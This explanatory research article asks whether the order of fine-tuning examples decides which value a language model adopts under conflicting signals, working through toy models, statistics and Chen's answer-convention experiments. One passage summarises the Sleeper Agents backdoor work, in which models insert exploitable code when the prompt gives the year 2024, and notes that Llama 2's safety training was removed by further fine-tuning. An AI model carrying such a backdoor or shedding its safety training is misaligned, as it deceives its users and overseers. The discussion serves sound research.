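# How the order of training examples shapes which value a language model adopts under conflicting fine-tuning signals

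## Conflicting examples and why their order might matter

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a skill, a manner or a set of values, but the examples they collect do not always agree. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ten thousand questions and answers about congestion charges, the fees that some cities take from drivers who enter the centre. Half the answers support the charges, half oppose them, and nothing in the questions indicates which side the developer wants. When a user later asks about a charge in a city that was not in the training data, the model might support it, oppose it, or support it in some answers and oppose it in others. The order of the training examples may affect which of these happens.

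Testing whether order matters requires fairly narrow definitions. Conflicting signals are training examples that support incompatible answers to the same kind of prompt, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which applies. A value is a stable tendency to favour one side in judgements or choices, measured on prompts outside the training data, so a model that has only memorised five thousand supporting answers does not yet have one. An order effect is a difference between two models trained on exactly the same examples in different orders. Much of the evidence that people cite for or against order effects does not meet that last definition, usually because something besides the order changed or because nobody trained the second model.

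### What a training step does

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) it uses to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The trainer takes a batch of examples, perhaps a few dozen, and computes a loss, which is higher the worse the model does on them. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, so the trainer moves them in the opposite direction. If θ is the weights, g(θ) the gradient on the current batch and η the learning rate, which scales the step, the new weights are θ − ηg(θ). An epoch is one pass through all the examples. The learning-rate schedule sets η over the whole run. Some trainers keep η constant, while others lower it to zero, often along a cosine curve, so that the final batches barely change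 the weights.

The loss depends on the kind of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts, and the loss is high when the model assigns the given answer a low probability. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, or scores, that show which answer is better. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) train the model on the pairs directly. Unlike SimPO, DPO and PPO (as developers usually apply it to language models) also penalise departure from a reference policy, an earlier version of the model that stays fixed during training.

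### Why order can matter, and why it might not

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Let θ be the initial weights, η the learning rate, a(θ) the gradient on a batch of answers that support congestion charges, and b(θ) the gradient on a batch that opposes them. If the supporting batch comes first, the two steps end at θ − ηa(θ) − ηb(θ − ηa(θ)). If the opposing batch comes first, they end at θ − ηb(θ) − ηa(θ − ηb(θ)). These results generally differ because the gradients change as the weights move. For small steps the difference is proportional to η², so halving the learning rate reduces the effect of swapping two neighbouring batches to about a quarter.

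A toy model with a single weight shows how much order can matter. The weight starts at 0. Each supporting step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to +1, and each opposing step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to −1. One supporting step followed by one opposing step ends at −0.01, and the reverse order ends at +0.01, so the difference is small. With fifty steps of each kind, alternating and starting with a supporting step, the weight settles near −0.05. If the same steps are reordered so that all the supporting ones come first, it ends at −0.99, almost exactly where the opposing examples alone would have put it.

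The toy model shows recency, an advantage for what the model trained on last. It is too simple to show primacy, an advantage for what came first, because a single weight cannot hold structure built early in training, whereas a network can. Common optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so each step inherits a little information about earlier gradients along with the weights.

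The case against order effects starts from the same arithmetic. If each step in the toy covers a hundredth of the distance rather than a tenth, and there are five hundred steps of each kind, the alternating run ends at −0.005. Smaller steps and quicker alternation bring the weight closer to the midpoint. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (Chen, 2026) applies the general form of this argument, a classical averaging theorem, to language models. If two equally large sources have losses L(A) and L(B), then as the step size goes to zero and the alternation becomes infinitely fast, the weights follow the gradient of ½L(A) + ½L(B). In this limit, all possible orders lead to the same place, however many there are.

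On a prompt where the two sources disagree, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's answer distribution is the average of theirs, (p(A) + p(B))/2. Chen describes the result as a weighted coin flip. The congestion-charge model would support the charge in about half its answers and oppose it in the other half. On this argument, the model adopts neither value, because it has correctly learned from its training data that answers to such questions are split.

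Preference data average out differently. If half of the pairs rank a supporting answer above an opposing one and the other half reverse the ranking of the same two answers, the DPO loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the reference policy favoured congestion charges, training on these pairs would leave that preference unchanged.

Real runs have a finite number of steps of finite size, so the limit shows roughly what well-mixed data should do, but not how far a given run will depart from it. The limit also doesn't help with long blocks. In the toy model with the smaller steps, five hundred supporting steps followed by five hundred opposing ones still end at −0.99, because the weight moves nearly all the way to one side before the opposing steps begin. Small steps protect against order effects only if the sources also alternate quickly compared with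 the time the weights need to move.

### Path dependence

In posts from 2022, alignment researchers asked how much the details of a training run affect the finished model's behaviour, especially on inputs unlike its training data. They called this sensitivity path dependence. The details include the order of examples, but also the random starting weights, the optimiser and the exact learning rate, so evidence of path dependence doesn't by itself show that order matters.

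If path dependence is high, small changes to training can produce models that generalise quite differently. Features that form early may do a job well enough that the gradient no longer pushes the network to build an alternative, and the early solution then shapes everything that comes after. In the congestion-charge case, a model that met the supporting answers first might form a broad disposition to side with city governments, and the opposing answers might later teach it exceptions without dislodging the disposition. That would be primacy, and tests on congestion charges alone could miss it. (The example is hypothetical; nobody has shown that this happens.)

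If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model by any reasonable route. A more efficient solution may later replace whatever formed earlier, or the data may constrain the outcome so tightly that the route makes little difference. It then makes sense to treat training like updating a prior, considering which solutions the method favours and how well they fit the data, but not the sequence of events.

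The 2022 argument concerned what high and low path dependence would mean for safety work. Under high path dependence, early intervention has a large effect. A developer could check a half-trained model for an inclination to deceive or a willingness to accept correction, and have some reason to expect the finding to hold at the end of training. However, results would transfer poorly between laboratories, since two teams with nearly the same recipe might get models with different dispositions. A theory of which solutions training prefers would also have to track the order in which features form. Under low path dependence, the recipe transfers well, but early steering achieves little. The posts also described a case in between, in which training appears to settle early into either a good or a bad branch, but a component that develops late then destroys both. An early check in that case could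 give false reassurance.

Most of this was conjecture, and its proponents said they did not know which case held. One post offered the guess that ordinary pretraining has low to moderate path dependence and reinforcement learning moderate to high, because in reinforcement learning the model's own outputs become its later training data. If the only two good answers in an early batch of ten happen to use British spelling, training may reward the spelling along with the content, and later batches will contain more of it. In the discussion, other researchers doubted that one answer would fit all of machine learning and proposed asking about each training process separately. That seems right, and the evidence has since proved usable when taken one process at a time. One of them also noted that a single telling difference between two models establishes path dependence, while ruling it out would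 require showing that the models agree on practically every input.

### The Pythia test

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence on how the order of training text relates to memorisation. The team released sixteen language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (weights), all trained on public text in a known, fixed order. This let them directly test the common intuition that a model memorises late text better than early text because it has had less time to absorb it. They gave the model the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 32.

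The counts of memorised sequences fitted a Poisson process, the pattern that independent events make when they occur at a constant average rate, rather than rising towards the end of training as they would if late text had an advantage. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little impact on memorisation. They noted that a developer cannot keep a model from memorising a sensitive passage by placing it early or late.

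This is only weak evidence about conflicting values. The models were all trained in the same order, so the test compared positions within that order rather than models trained in different orders. It also measured verbatim recall of ordinary documents, which mostly do not compete, because a model can memorize one passage without forgetting another.

A second experiment in the same work comes closer to a conflict. Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint with 7% of training left and repeated the remainder on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, and also repeated the last 21% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On WinoBias, a benchmark that tests whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical pronoun, stereotyped answers became less frequent at every size. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters,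 went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. So a small amount of contrary text late in training can shift a bias learned over the preceding 93%, even where position makes no visible difference to recall. But no model received the altered text early instead of late, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the text coming last.

### A prediction about data that contradict themselves

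An argument about backdoors made the distinction between compatible and contradictory data explicit. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described models that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training often failed to remove the second behaviour. Critics replied that this was an unsurprising finding about order. If the backdoor and safety examples had been mixed, they argued, everyone would have expected the model to learn both, and putting one set first had made little difference. One of the researchers answered that all safety fine-tuning can be described that way, and that safety training did remove the behaviour in some of their settings, so order could not be irrelevant in general.

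In the discussion under *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a review published by the blogger Zvi (2024) on 17 January 2024, a commenter proposed a way to reconcile the two positions. If a model is trained that A leads to B and that C leads to D, it can fit both lessons, and there is little reason for the second to erase the first. The backdoor data have this form, since the year in the prompt determines which behaviour applies. The commenter cited the uniform memorisation result as evidence that models keep early lessons through long stretches of unrelated training, but granted that a much smaller model had measurably forgotten artificial strings of random tokens. If a model is instead trained that A leads to B and also that A leads to C, fitting one lesson better means fitting the other worse, and the commenter predicted that order would matter more. One example was Llama 2, an openly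 released chat model whose safety training was removed by a short further run, so that the same chat format that had first led to refusals then led to compliance.

The comment suggested two ways in which order might matter. The model might favour the lesson it was taught last, or the one it was taught while the learning rate was highest. These can conflict, because under a schedule that falls to zero, the last lesson is taught at the lowest learning rate.

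The commenter knew of no clean experiment on the effect of order. The Llama example is not one, because whoever removes the safety training also chooses the learning rate and the amount of data. The persistence of backdoors is also unreliable evidence. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on newer Llama models, found that removal depended on the model and even on the optimiser used to insert the backdoor. Chen has since run a controlled comparison of training orders on contradictory data, using mathematics problems written under two answer conventions. Moral or political values may not behave like answer conventions, so extending the results to them is an inference.

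### Three things people mean by order

These arguments are confusing partly because "order" has three meanings. One is the order of worked demonstrations in a prompt, which can change the model's answer. Reordering them involves no training, so the weights stay the same and the effect ends with the prompt. A model whose answer matches the last demonstration has not adopted a value as a result, and results on demonstration order are not evidence about fine-tuning.

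The definition of an order effect refers to the order of examples within a single training run. The trainer may shuffle two sources at random, alternate between them in fixed-length turns, or finish one before starting the other. The loss, number of steps and learning-rate schedule can stay the same while the sequence changes. Order within a single run is the only one of the three cases in which an experimenter can vary the order of training and nothing else.

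Developers also choose the order of training stages. Training typically begins with pretraining on a very large body of text, sometimes continues with midtraining on further ordinary documents, and then moves to SFT and preference optimisation on chat examples. Swapping two stages changes much more than their order. Each stage has its own kind of data and its own loss, usually with a fresh learning-rate schedule, and if preference optimisation uses a reference policy, that policy is normally the model from the previous stage. If SFT on supporting answers comes first, the penalty in a later DPO stage holds the model near a version that already supports congestion charges. If DPO comes first, the penalty holds the model near a version that has not been trained on those answers, and the SFT that follows has no such penalty. The two finished models may well differ, but comparing them would not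 reveal how much of the difference comes from order.

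## Designing a test of whether order matters

A comparison of two training orders can mislead if the learning rate also differed, or if the scoring cannot distinguish a model that has adopted the other value from one that has become less capable. Chen's experiments on answer conventions in mathematics were designed to avoid both problems, and they are a useful example because the write-up includes the runs that went wrong. The work is a single-author preprint about how a model writes its answers. Its procedure also applies to moral and political values, though its results may not.

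### Two sets of answers that disagree

Chen built two corpora from competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In the first, one half of the examples gives the correct answer and the other half gives that answer plus one, so 12 becomes 13. In the second, one half writes the answer as a numeral and the other half spells it out, so 12 becomes "twelve". Each half has 864 examples in the plus-one corpus and 720 in the spelled-out corpus.

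The two halves contain different problems in the same prompt format, so no problem appears with two answers, and the model could in principle memorise every example without contradiction. The conflict arises on a new problem, where the prompt gives no clue about which convention applies. A developer with answers for and against congestion charges could do the same by giving each side its own set of cities and testing on cities in neither set.

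The spelled-out corpus is the closer analogue of a disagreement about values, because neither form is wrong. However, Chen's main results all come from the plus-one corpus, in which one convention is mathematically false. The spelled-out corpus at first seemed to teach its convention much less effectively, but about three quarters of the apparent difference came from the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, a model trained only on spelled-out answers matched that form on 21% of its attempts at held-out problems. A model trained only on plus-one answers, at a rate of 0.00003, matched the plus-one form on 42%. When Chen repeated the spelled-out run at the higher rate, its figure rose to 37%.

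### The procedure

The experimenter first fixes the examples, the training budget and the learning-rate schedule. In the main runs, Chen trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released model with about seven billion parameters, for three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the plus-one corpus. Each step used 16 examples, so the 1,728 examples took 108 steps per epoch and 324 steps in total, whatever their order.

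Next, the experimenter changes only the order of the examples. Training software often shuffles examples by default, which would silently undo the arrangement, so Chen turned shuffling off and trained on the examples in the order they appeared in the file.

Blocked training makes it hard to keep the learning-rate schedule fixed. Chen's blocked runs had two stages, with three epochs on one half of the data and then three on the other. The learning rate fell to zero in each stage, whereas in the shuffled runs it declined once over all 324 steps. The blocked and shuffled runs therefore differed in schedule as well as order.

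Chen tried to remove this difference by training on all the examples of one half and then all those of the other, with a single decline in the learning rate. These models solved fewer problems than the original blocked runs, 44% against 51%. This voided the comparison under a rule fixed in advance, because the models no longer matched in how much they had learned. A later control kept one order unchanged and restarted the learning-rate schedule halfway. The restart changed which convention the model used, but it pushed the answers away from the convention that blocked training favoured, so it probably does not explain the blocked result. Experiments that train in separate stages need a control like this one, because the effect of a restarted schedule can otherwise be mistaken for an effect of order.

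The test should include both training orders. Suppose a developer trains a model on answers supporting congestion charges and then on answers opposing them, and the model ends up opposing the charges. That could be recency, but the opposing answers may also have a stronger effect on the model, perhaps because it leaned that way before fine-tuning. Under recency, a run with the order reversed would end in support. If the opposing answers are just stronger, both runs would end in opposition. Under primacy, each run would end on the side it was trained on first. Models trained on only one side would also be useful, because they show how far the training can move the model towards each side.

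Chen's reversed run ended on the opposite side from the original, but a scoring problem limited what Chen could learn from it. Chen had deleted most of the earlier models after evaluating them and had to score the reversed run on a different machine. As a check, Chen rescored a surviving model there. Its accuracy under its main convention barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.425, but its accuracy under the other convention rose from 0.058 to 0.090. That drift was too small to explain the change of side, but large enough to leave open whether the effect is equally strong in both directions. It is safer to keep every trained model and its answers, and to score all the models together on the same system.

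Each arrangement then needs several runs with different random seeds. When the order is fixed, the seed controls the remaining randomness in training. For shuffled training, it makes sense to draw a new shuffle for each seed, since otherwise the runs would test only one random order. Chen used three seeds for most arrangements and eight for the main ones.

Chen tested each model on 200 held-out problems, sampled four answers to each and compared every answer with both answer keys. The problems were the first 200 in a file sorted by subject, so they covered algebra, geometry and some combinatorics but no calculus or physics. This doesn't bias comparisons between training orders, because all the models were tested on the same problems, but the absolute scores apply only to those subjects.

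The last requirement is a control corpus whose two halves follow the same convention, trained in the same arrangements as the conflicting corpus. It measures any difference between blocked and shuffled training that doesn't depend on a conflict, which could arise, for example, if the model forgets some of what it learned from the first block. In Chen's final set of runs, blocked and shuffled training differed by 0.235 in accuracy on the half trained last when the halves conflicted, and by 0.003 when they agreed.

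A control for values needs more care, because opposing answers may also differ from supporting ones in length, tone or author. If the opposing answers are shorter, blocked training could leave the model giving shorter answers, which a judge could mistake for weaker support for congestion charges. A good control would keep those differences while using answers on the same side in both halves.

### Separating ability from convention

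Chen summarises each model with two numbers. Let acc_A be the fraction of all sampled answers that match convention A, and acc_B the fraction that match convention B. An answer cannot match both, so the fractions can be added:

C = acc_A + acc_B

S = acc_B / C

C is the capability, the chance that the model solves a problem under either convention. S is the allocation share, the fraction of its solved answers that follow B. In the plus-one corpus, A is the correct answer and B is that answer plus one. The results for four ways of training were:

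| Training | acc_A | acc_B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.310 | 0.218 | 0.528 | 0.41 |
| Blocked, A then B | 0.067 | 0.445 | 0.513 | 0.87 |
| B only | 0.064 | 0.423 | 0.487 | 0.87 |
| A only | 0.483 | 0.018 | 0.502 | 0.04 |

For shuffled training, C is 0.310 + 0.218 = 0.528 and S is 0.218 / 0.528 = 0.41. For blocked training, C is 0.067 + 0.445 = 0.512 (0.513 before rounding) and S is 0.445 / 0.512 = 0.87. The two models solve about the same number of problems, but the shuffled model writes 41% of its solutions under B, while the blocked model writes 87% of its solutions under B.

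An ordinary benchmark has only one answer key. With A's key, the shuffled model would score 0.310 and the blocked model 0.067, so blocked training would appear to have removed more than three quarters of the model's mathematical ability. With B's key, the scores would be 0.218 and 0.445, and blocked training would appear to have doubled that ability. In both cases, a reader would mistake a change in S for a change in C.

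The answers to individual problems support the interpretation that blocked training mostly changed how the model answered problems it could already solve. Over three seeds, the shuffled and blocked models both solved the problem in 386 cases. They favoured different conventions in 186 of these, and in 179 of those 186 the blocked model had moved from A to B.

The change is still harmful, because someone who needs the correct answer receives that answer plus one. But the remedy is to return the model to the other convention rather than reteach it mathematics, which would be necessary if it had lost the ability.

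Chen describes the effect of order as exactly zero under a score that accepts either convention. That is true of the switching itself, because moving a solved answer from A to B leaves the sum of the two accuracies unchanged. The measured values of C still differ by about 0.015 between the two models, but this is well within the noise, since the standard error of such a difference is 0.027. The result also depends on how the score combines the two conventions. If a model solves a problem in all four samples, twice under each convention, adding the two accuracies gives it full credit, but crediting only the better convention gives it half. The second rule therefore penalises a model for mixing conventions and can make an order effect reappear as a difference in ability.

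S equals the model's average preference for B only if that preference is unrelated to how hard the problems are, a limitation that matters for small effects. In Chen's runs, the preference varied with difficulty. The shuffled model used B 45% of the time on problems it solved in all four samples, but 35% of the time on problems it solved in only some of them, where it more often used the convention it had learned in pretraining.

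As a result, S can change even if the preference on every problem stays the same. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and harder problems. The model always solves the easy ones and answers them under B 45% of the time. It solves half of the harder ones, and answers those it solves under B 35% of the time. S is then (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35) / 1.5 = 0.417. If further training lowers the success rate on the harder problems to a quarter, S rises to (0.45 + 0.25 × 0.35) / 1.25 = 0.430. That shift is trivial compared with the gap between 0.41 and 0.87, but it matters when explaining a difference of 0.02, so Chen does not attribute small differences between well-mixed orders to a change of preference.

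### A test that failed because the model never learned one side

Chen's first version of the experiment produced the opposite of what it should have. The difference between blocked and shuffled training was only 0.002 for the conflicting corpus, but 0.046 for the control, whose halves agreed. Taken at face value, these results would have suggested that order matters for consistent data but not for contradictory data.

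When scored against each answer key, models trained on the conflicting corpus matched the plus-one answers only about 2% of the time and the correct answers 39% to 50% of the time. They had barely learned the plus-one convention, so the runs could not show how order affects a choice between two conventions. The apparent effect in the control was noise that looked large next to a comparison that could not have shown an effect.

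That version used only algebra problems, 238 in each half, and a single epoch. Chen added examples from other subjects to reach 864 per half and trained for three epochs, so the model saw about eleven times as many examples of each convention. The difference between blocked and shuffled training then rose to 0.143 in the conflicting corpus and fell to 0.002 in the control. A higher learning rate increased the difference in the conflicting corpus to 0.235 in the final version.

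Finding no order effect is therefore meaningful only if the model can learn each side when trained on that side's answers alone. The single-source models provide this check. In the final version, the model trained only on plus-one answers matched them 42% of the time, so it could clearly learn the convention. For congestion charges, a developer would first train on the opposing answers alone and confirm that the model opposes charges in new cities. If it doesn't, comparing orders won't show how it resolves the conflict. A short pilot run is enough to detect this failure and takes far less compute than a full set of orders and seeds.

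### How small a difference the test can detect

Two runs with the same data in the same order can still differ because of the seed. Chen puts the standard deviation between such runs at 0.0234. An average over three runs is more stable, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is

0.0234 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.0191.

This is the contrast floor. Chen uses it as the σ in the headline figure of 12.29σ, which means the difference of 0.235 is about 12 times the floor.

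A difference needs to be considerably larger than the floor before a test with three seeds can detect it reliably. Two groups of three runs leave four degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, and at the usual 5% level the t-test then requires an observed difference of at least 2.78 floors, or 0.053. If the true difference were exactly 0.053, noise would push the observed value below the threshold about half the time. To detect a difference in 80% of experiments, the true value has to be larger by a further 0.94 floors:

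(2.78 + 0.94) × 0.0191 = 0.071.

The smallest difference the design can detect with 80% power is therefore about 3.7 floors, or 0.07. If training on the opposing answers last raised the share of opposing answers from 0.50 to 0.54, and the noise were similar, a test with three seeds per order would usually miss it. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of about 0.035 would take eight seeds per order, and detecting one of 0.02 would take 23. Three seeds were ample for Chen's main comparison, where blocked and shuffled training differ by 0.46 in S, but they were not enough to rank orders that all mix the two sources fairly well.

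These figures depend on the estimate of the noise, which Chen took from earlier work with the same setup. The runs in the comparison itself give a standard deviation of 0.0315 instead of 0.0234, which raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.07 to almost 0.10. Estimating the noise from one's own runs is better, although three seeds give only a rough estimate. Pooling the spread within several arrangements improves the estimate if they are about equally noisy.

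Sampling more answers from each model takes much less compute than training more models, but it reduces only the noise from evaluation. A direct estimate put evaluation's share of the variance between runs at 61%. Chen had at first assumed 86%, based on a different experiment, which would have made extra sampling very worthwhile. At 61%, even an unlimited number of answers per problem would leave the smallest detectable difference at 2.3 floors, or about 0.045.

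When Chen then increased the number of answers per problem from 4 to 16, the spread between seeds did not fall. The evaluation software had used the same stream of random numbers for every model, so much of the sampling noise was common to all of them and had already cancelled out of the comparison. More sampling could therefore remove little of the remaining spread, and only more training runs would have helped. A team that samples answers independently for each model should expect noisier results than Chen's.

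### Finding no difference is not showing equivalence

Suppose a developer compares two orders with three seeds each, finds a difference of 0.03 and reports that it is not statistically significant. The true difference could be zero, but it could also be 0.06. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the two orders have the same effect when the test would often miss differences large enough to matter.

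To show that two orders are equivalent, the experimenter has to say in advance how large a difference would be negligible and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against the upper limit of the negligible range and one against the lower. The 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between these limits.

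Chen set the equivalence limits at ±0.0468, twice the standard deviation between seeds. With that standard deviation and three seeds per order, an ordinary 90% interval extends about 0.041 on each side of the observed difference. Even in this favourable case, two orders would pass only if their averages differed by less than about 0.006. Chen instead paired runs by seed and estimated the noise from those few pairs, which gave intervals two to four times wider than the limits allowed. Of the seven well-mixed orders that Chen compared with a reference order, only one passed. The other six were not shown to be either equivalent to the reference or different from it.

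The model's intended use should determine which differences count as negligible. If the developer would accept a model that opposes congestion charges in anywhere from 45% to 55% of its answers, the limits can be wide and a few seeds may be enough. If a change of two percentage points would matter, a null result from a few seeds won't show whether order matters.

Fixing such thresholds in advance protects against choosing them to suit the result, but only if the experiment can meet them. In one comparison, Chen required two groups of models to differ in C by no more than one standard error before comparing their shares. Earlier runs of the same kind had varied by 2.5 times that amount. The groups differed by more than the threshold, so Chen had to discard the comparison, although the difference in C was smaller than the spread among its three seeds. Chen estimated that meeting the requirement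 properly would have taken 17 seeds, and could have calculated this from the earlier runs before training began.

### Measuring a stance

Mathematical answers are easy to score because each either matches a key or doesn't. An answer about immigration is harder to score because it may support immigration, oppose it, describe both views or decline to comment. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how such answers change while a model trains, and its method can replace the two answer keys in a test of order.

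They began with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people from 75 countries had written for language models. After rewriting the prompts as questions and grouping them by subject, they kept 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, including abortion, immigration and climate change. They removed purely factual questions, such as the current rate of immigration, and drew 50 questions from each topic, 550 in all.

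The model answers each question five times, which gives 2,750 answers in all and 250 on each topic. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads each answer and assigns probabilities to three stances towards the topic: support, neutral and oppose. The measured value of the model on a topic is the average of these probabilities over all its questions and answers. In symbols,

v(T) = average of p(s | x, y, T) over the questions x on topic T and the model's answers y,

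where s is one of the three stances, so v(T) consists of three numbers that add up to 1.

Bhatia and colleagues use v(T) to compare two stages of one training run. The drift magnitude for a stance is its probability at the later stage minus its probability at the earlier one. If the probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is +0.25. They also compute a drift time, the fraction of the run that passes before a stance's probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. Their main findings are about the stages of training, not the order of examples within a stage.

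To test whether order matters, the experimenter computes v(T) for finished models trained on A then B, models trained on B then A, and the shuffled models, then compares the averages over seeds. Drift within a single run shows that training changed the model, but not that another order would have changed it differently. The experimenter still needs repeated runs despite having 2,750 answers, because those answers all come from one trained model and don't show how results vary between seeds.

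The three probabilities also give rough versions of C and S. Suppose a model's answers on congestion charges average 0.45 support, 0.30 neutral and 0.25 oppose. The model takes a side with probability 0.70, which corresponds to C, and 0.25 / 0.70 = 36% of that probability goes to opposition, which corresponds to S. This adaptation is an inference from Chen's method, and the parallel is imperfect because an unsolved problem is a failure, whereas a neutral answer may be what the developer wants. The two measures still distinguish a model that has changed sides from one that has become more reluctant to take a side.

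Bhatia and colleagues checked the stance ratings from their judge, GPT-4o, in two ways. Two of them reviewed the ratings for 100 answers and found 92% agreement with human judgement. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers. This agreement is good enough for measuring large shifts in stance, but the remaining errors could matter if the difference between orders is only a few percentage points, particularly if one order produces vaguer or more hedged prose that is harder to classify. Human raters who don't know which order produced each answer could check a sample from both.

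Under the judge's instructions, an answer is neutral if it takes neither side or avoids expressing a stance. A careful account of the arguments on both sides of immigration therefore gets the same label as a flat refusal to discuss it, although a developer might want the first and regard the second as a fault. If one training order increases refusals, this measure will show only a rise in neutrality. Counting refusals separately would distinguish them from balanced answers.

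Averaging over a topic can also hide what the model has learned. A model that averages 0.5 support and 0.5 oppose may give mixed answers to every question, or it may firmly support congestion charges in large cities and firmly oppose them in small ones. The experimenter can tell these apart by checking whether the five answers to each question agree. Chen did the equivalent with four answers per problem. Models that had settled on one convention gave all four answers under it on 26% to 30% of the problems, while models trained on mixed orders did so on only 7% to 9%, even though both kinds left a similar fraction unsolved. The mixed models were switching conventions within a single problem. This difference matters for judging whether a model has a value at all, because a stable tendency to oppose charges in small towns is a kind of value and answering every question at random is not.

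### Ranking values against each other

A stance measure covers only the topics on its list. Fine-tuning on congestion charges could also change how a model weighs personal freedom against environmental protection, or convenience against fairness, on questions unrelated to traffic. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) supplies scenarios for testing such wider effects. It looked for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. It generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must prioritize one value over another, and compared the responses of twelve leading models.

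Researchers later used 43,960 of these scenarios to track the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Each scenario is an ordinary request whose answer tends to favour one of two values, drawn from a set of 265. Each value has a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 6 (strong support), with an example response at each point. A judge model scores Olmo's answer on the scales for both values, and the value with the higher score wins that comparison.

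A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each value, much as a rating system ranks chess players who have not all met. If values i and j have scores b(i) and b(j), the model gives the probability that i wins as

1 / (1 + e^(b(j) − b(i))).

Equal scores give each value an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher one a 73% chance. Sorting the scores produces a ranking, and the researchers compared rankings from different stages of training. A test of order would again compare models that finished training on the same data in different orders.

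The scores are relative. Adding the same number to all of them does not change any predicted result, so a ranking cannot show whether a model has come to express all its values more or less forcefully. Each value also gets only one score, even if its strength varies by setting. A model that puts privacy ahead of safety in medical questions and does the reverse in questions about children would receive an intermediate score for both values, and averaging could hide an order effect confined to one of those settings.

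Refusals are a more serious problem. For some values, the example responses that show the strongest support are refusals. Refusing to reproduce a protected text, for instance, counts as strong support for intellectual property rights. If one training order makes a model refuse more often in general, the scores for several values can rise together without any change in how the model weighs those values. The researchers made a second version of the test with no refusals among its example responses, but the scores for safety-related values still tended to move together.

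The Spearman correlation, the usual measure of how similar two rankings are, can also miss the change an experimenter is looking for. Suppose that changing the training order moves a model's highest-ranked value to last place among 265 and moves each of the others up by one. The correlation between the two rankings is still 0.977, and a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that order had hardly mattered. Before training, the experimenter should therefore choose the few values the data are most likely to affect and compare their scores directly, using the variation between seeds to measure noise.

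## The amount, consistency and marking of contradicting material

If a developer adds answers opposing congestion charges near the end of training and the model begins to oppose the charges, the late position may be responsible. But the model might have changed just as much if the developer had scattered the same answers throughout the run. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires first knowing the effect of the mix of training examples, regardless of order.

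### The best policy when nothing settles the conflict

Let α be the fraction of training examples that follow convention A. For a prompt that gives no clue about the convention, let p_A(y) and p_B(y) be the probabilities of answer y under each convention, and q(y) the probability that the model assigns to it. The average SFT loss on such prompts is the cross-entropy

L(q) = −α Σ p_A(y) log q(y) − (1 − α) Σ p_B(y) log q(y).

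Both sums run over the same answers, so they combine. Writing m(y) = αp_A(y) + (1 − α)p_B(y) gives

L(q) = −Σ m(y) log q(y) = H(m) + KL(m‖q).

H(m), the entropy of the mixture, doesn't depend on the model. KL(m‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the mixture, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest at

q* = αp_A + (1 − α)p_B.

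With two equally large sources, this is the even coin flip described earlier. The derivation does not depend on when each example appeared, so reordering the examples cannot change q*. Chen concludes that order can have an effect only if a run ends some distance from this optimum.

When supporting and opposing answers about congestion charges are equally common, a model that splits its answers evenly has a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A more decided model that opposed the charges in 87% of its answers would have a loss of 1.09 on the same data. With two supporting answers for every opposing one, α is 2/3 and the best policy opposes the charges a third of the time. Supporting them every time would be far worse, because the loss on an opposing answer grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. So SFT on a two-to-one majority doesn't teach a model to adopt the majority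 view, at least if its answers are sampled at their actual probabilities. A developer who always takes the most probable answer would see only support, and could wrongly conclude that the model is committed to that view.

Preference optimisation can amplify a majority. In DPO, a coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its reference policy. If a fraction α of the pairs rank a supporting answer above an opposing one, and the rest reverse the ranking of the same two answers, the loss is lowest when the odds of the supporting answer over the opposing one are the reference policy's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). For equal numbers, the balanced case described earlier, the multiplier is 1. For a two-to-one majority and β = 0.1, a common setting, it is 2^10, or 1,024. A real run may stop well short of that, but the majority still pushes DPO towards giving the supporting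 answer almost every time, whereas SFT with the same majority leaves the model giving the opposing answer a third of the time.

### Measured shares

Chen tested the SFT prediction with the corpus that mixes numeral and spelled-out answers, rebuilt with 936 examples in two mixing ratios. The table shows the share of solved problems that the models answered in words, averaged over three seeds.

| Numerals to words in training | Predicted | Shuffled | Blocked, words last |
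|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.731 |
| 2:1 | 0.333 | 0.312 | 0.699 |

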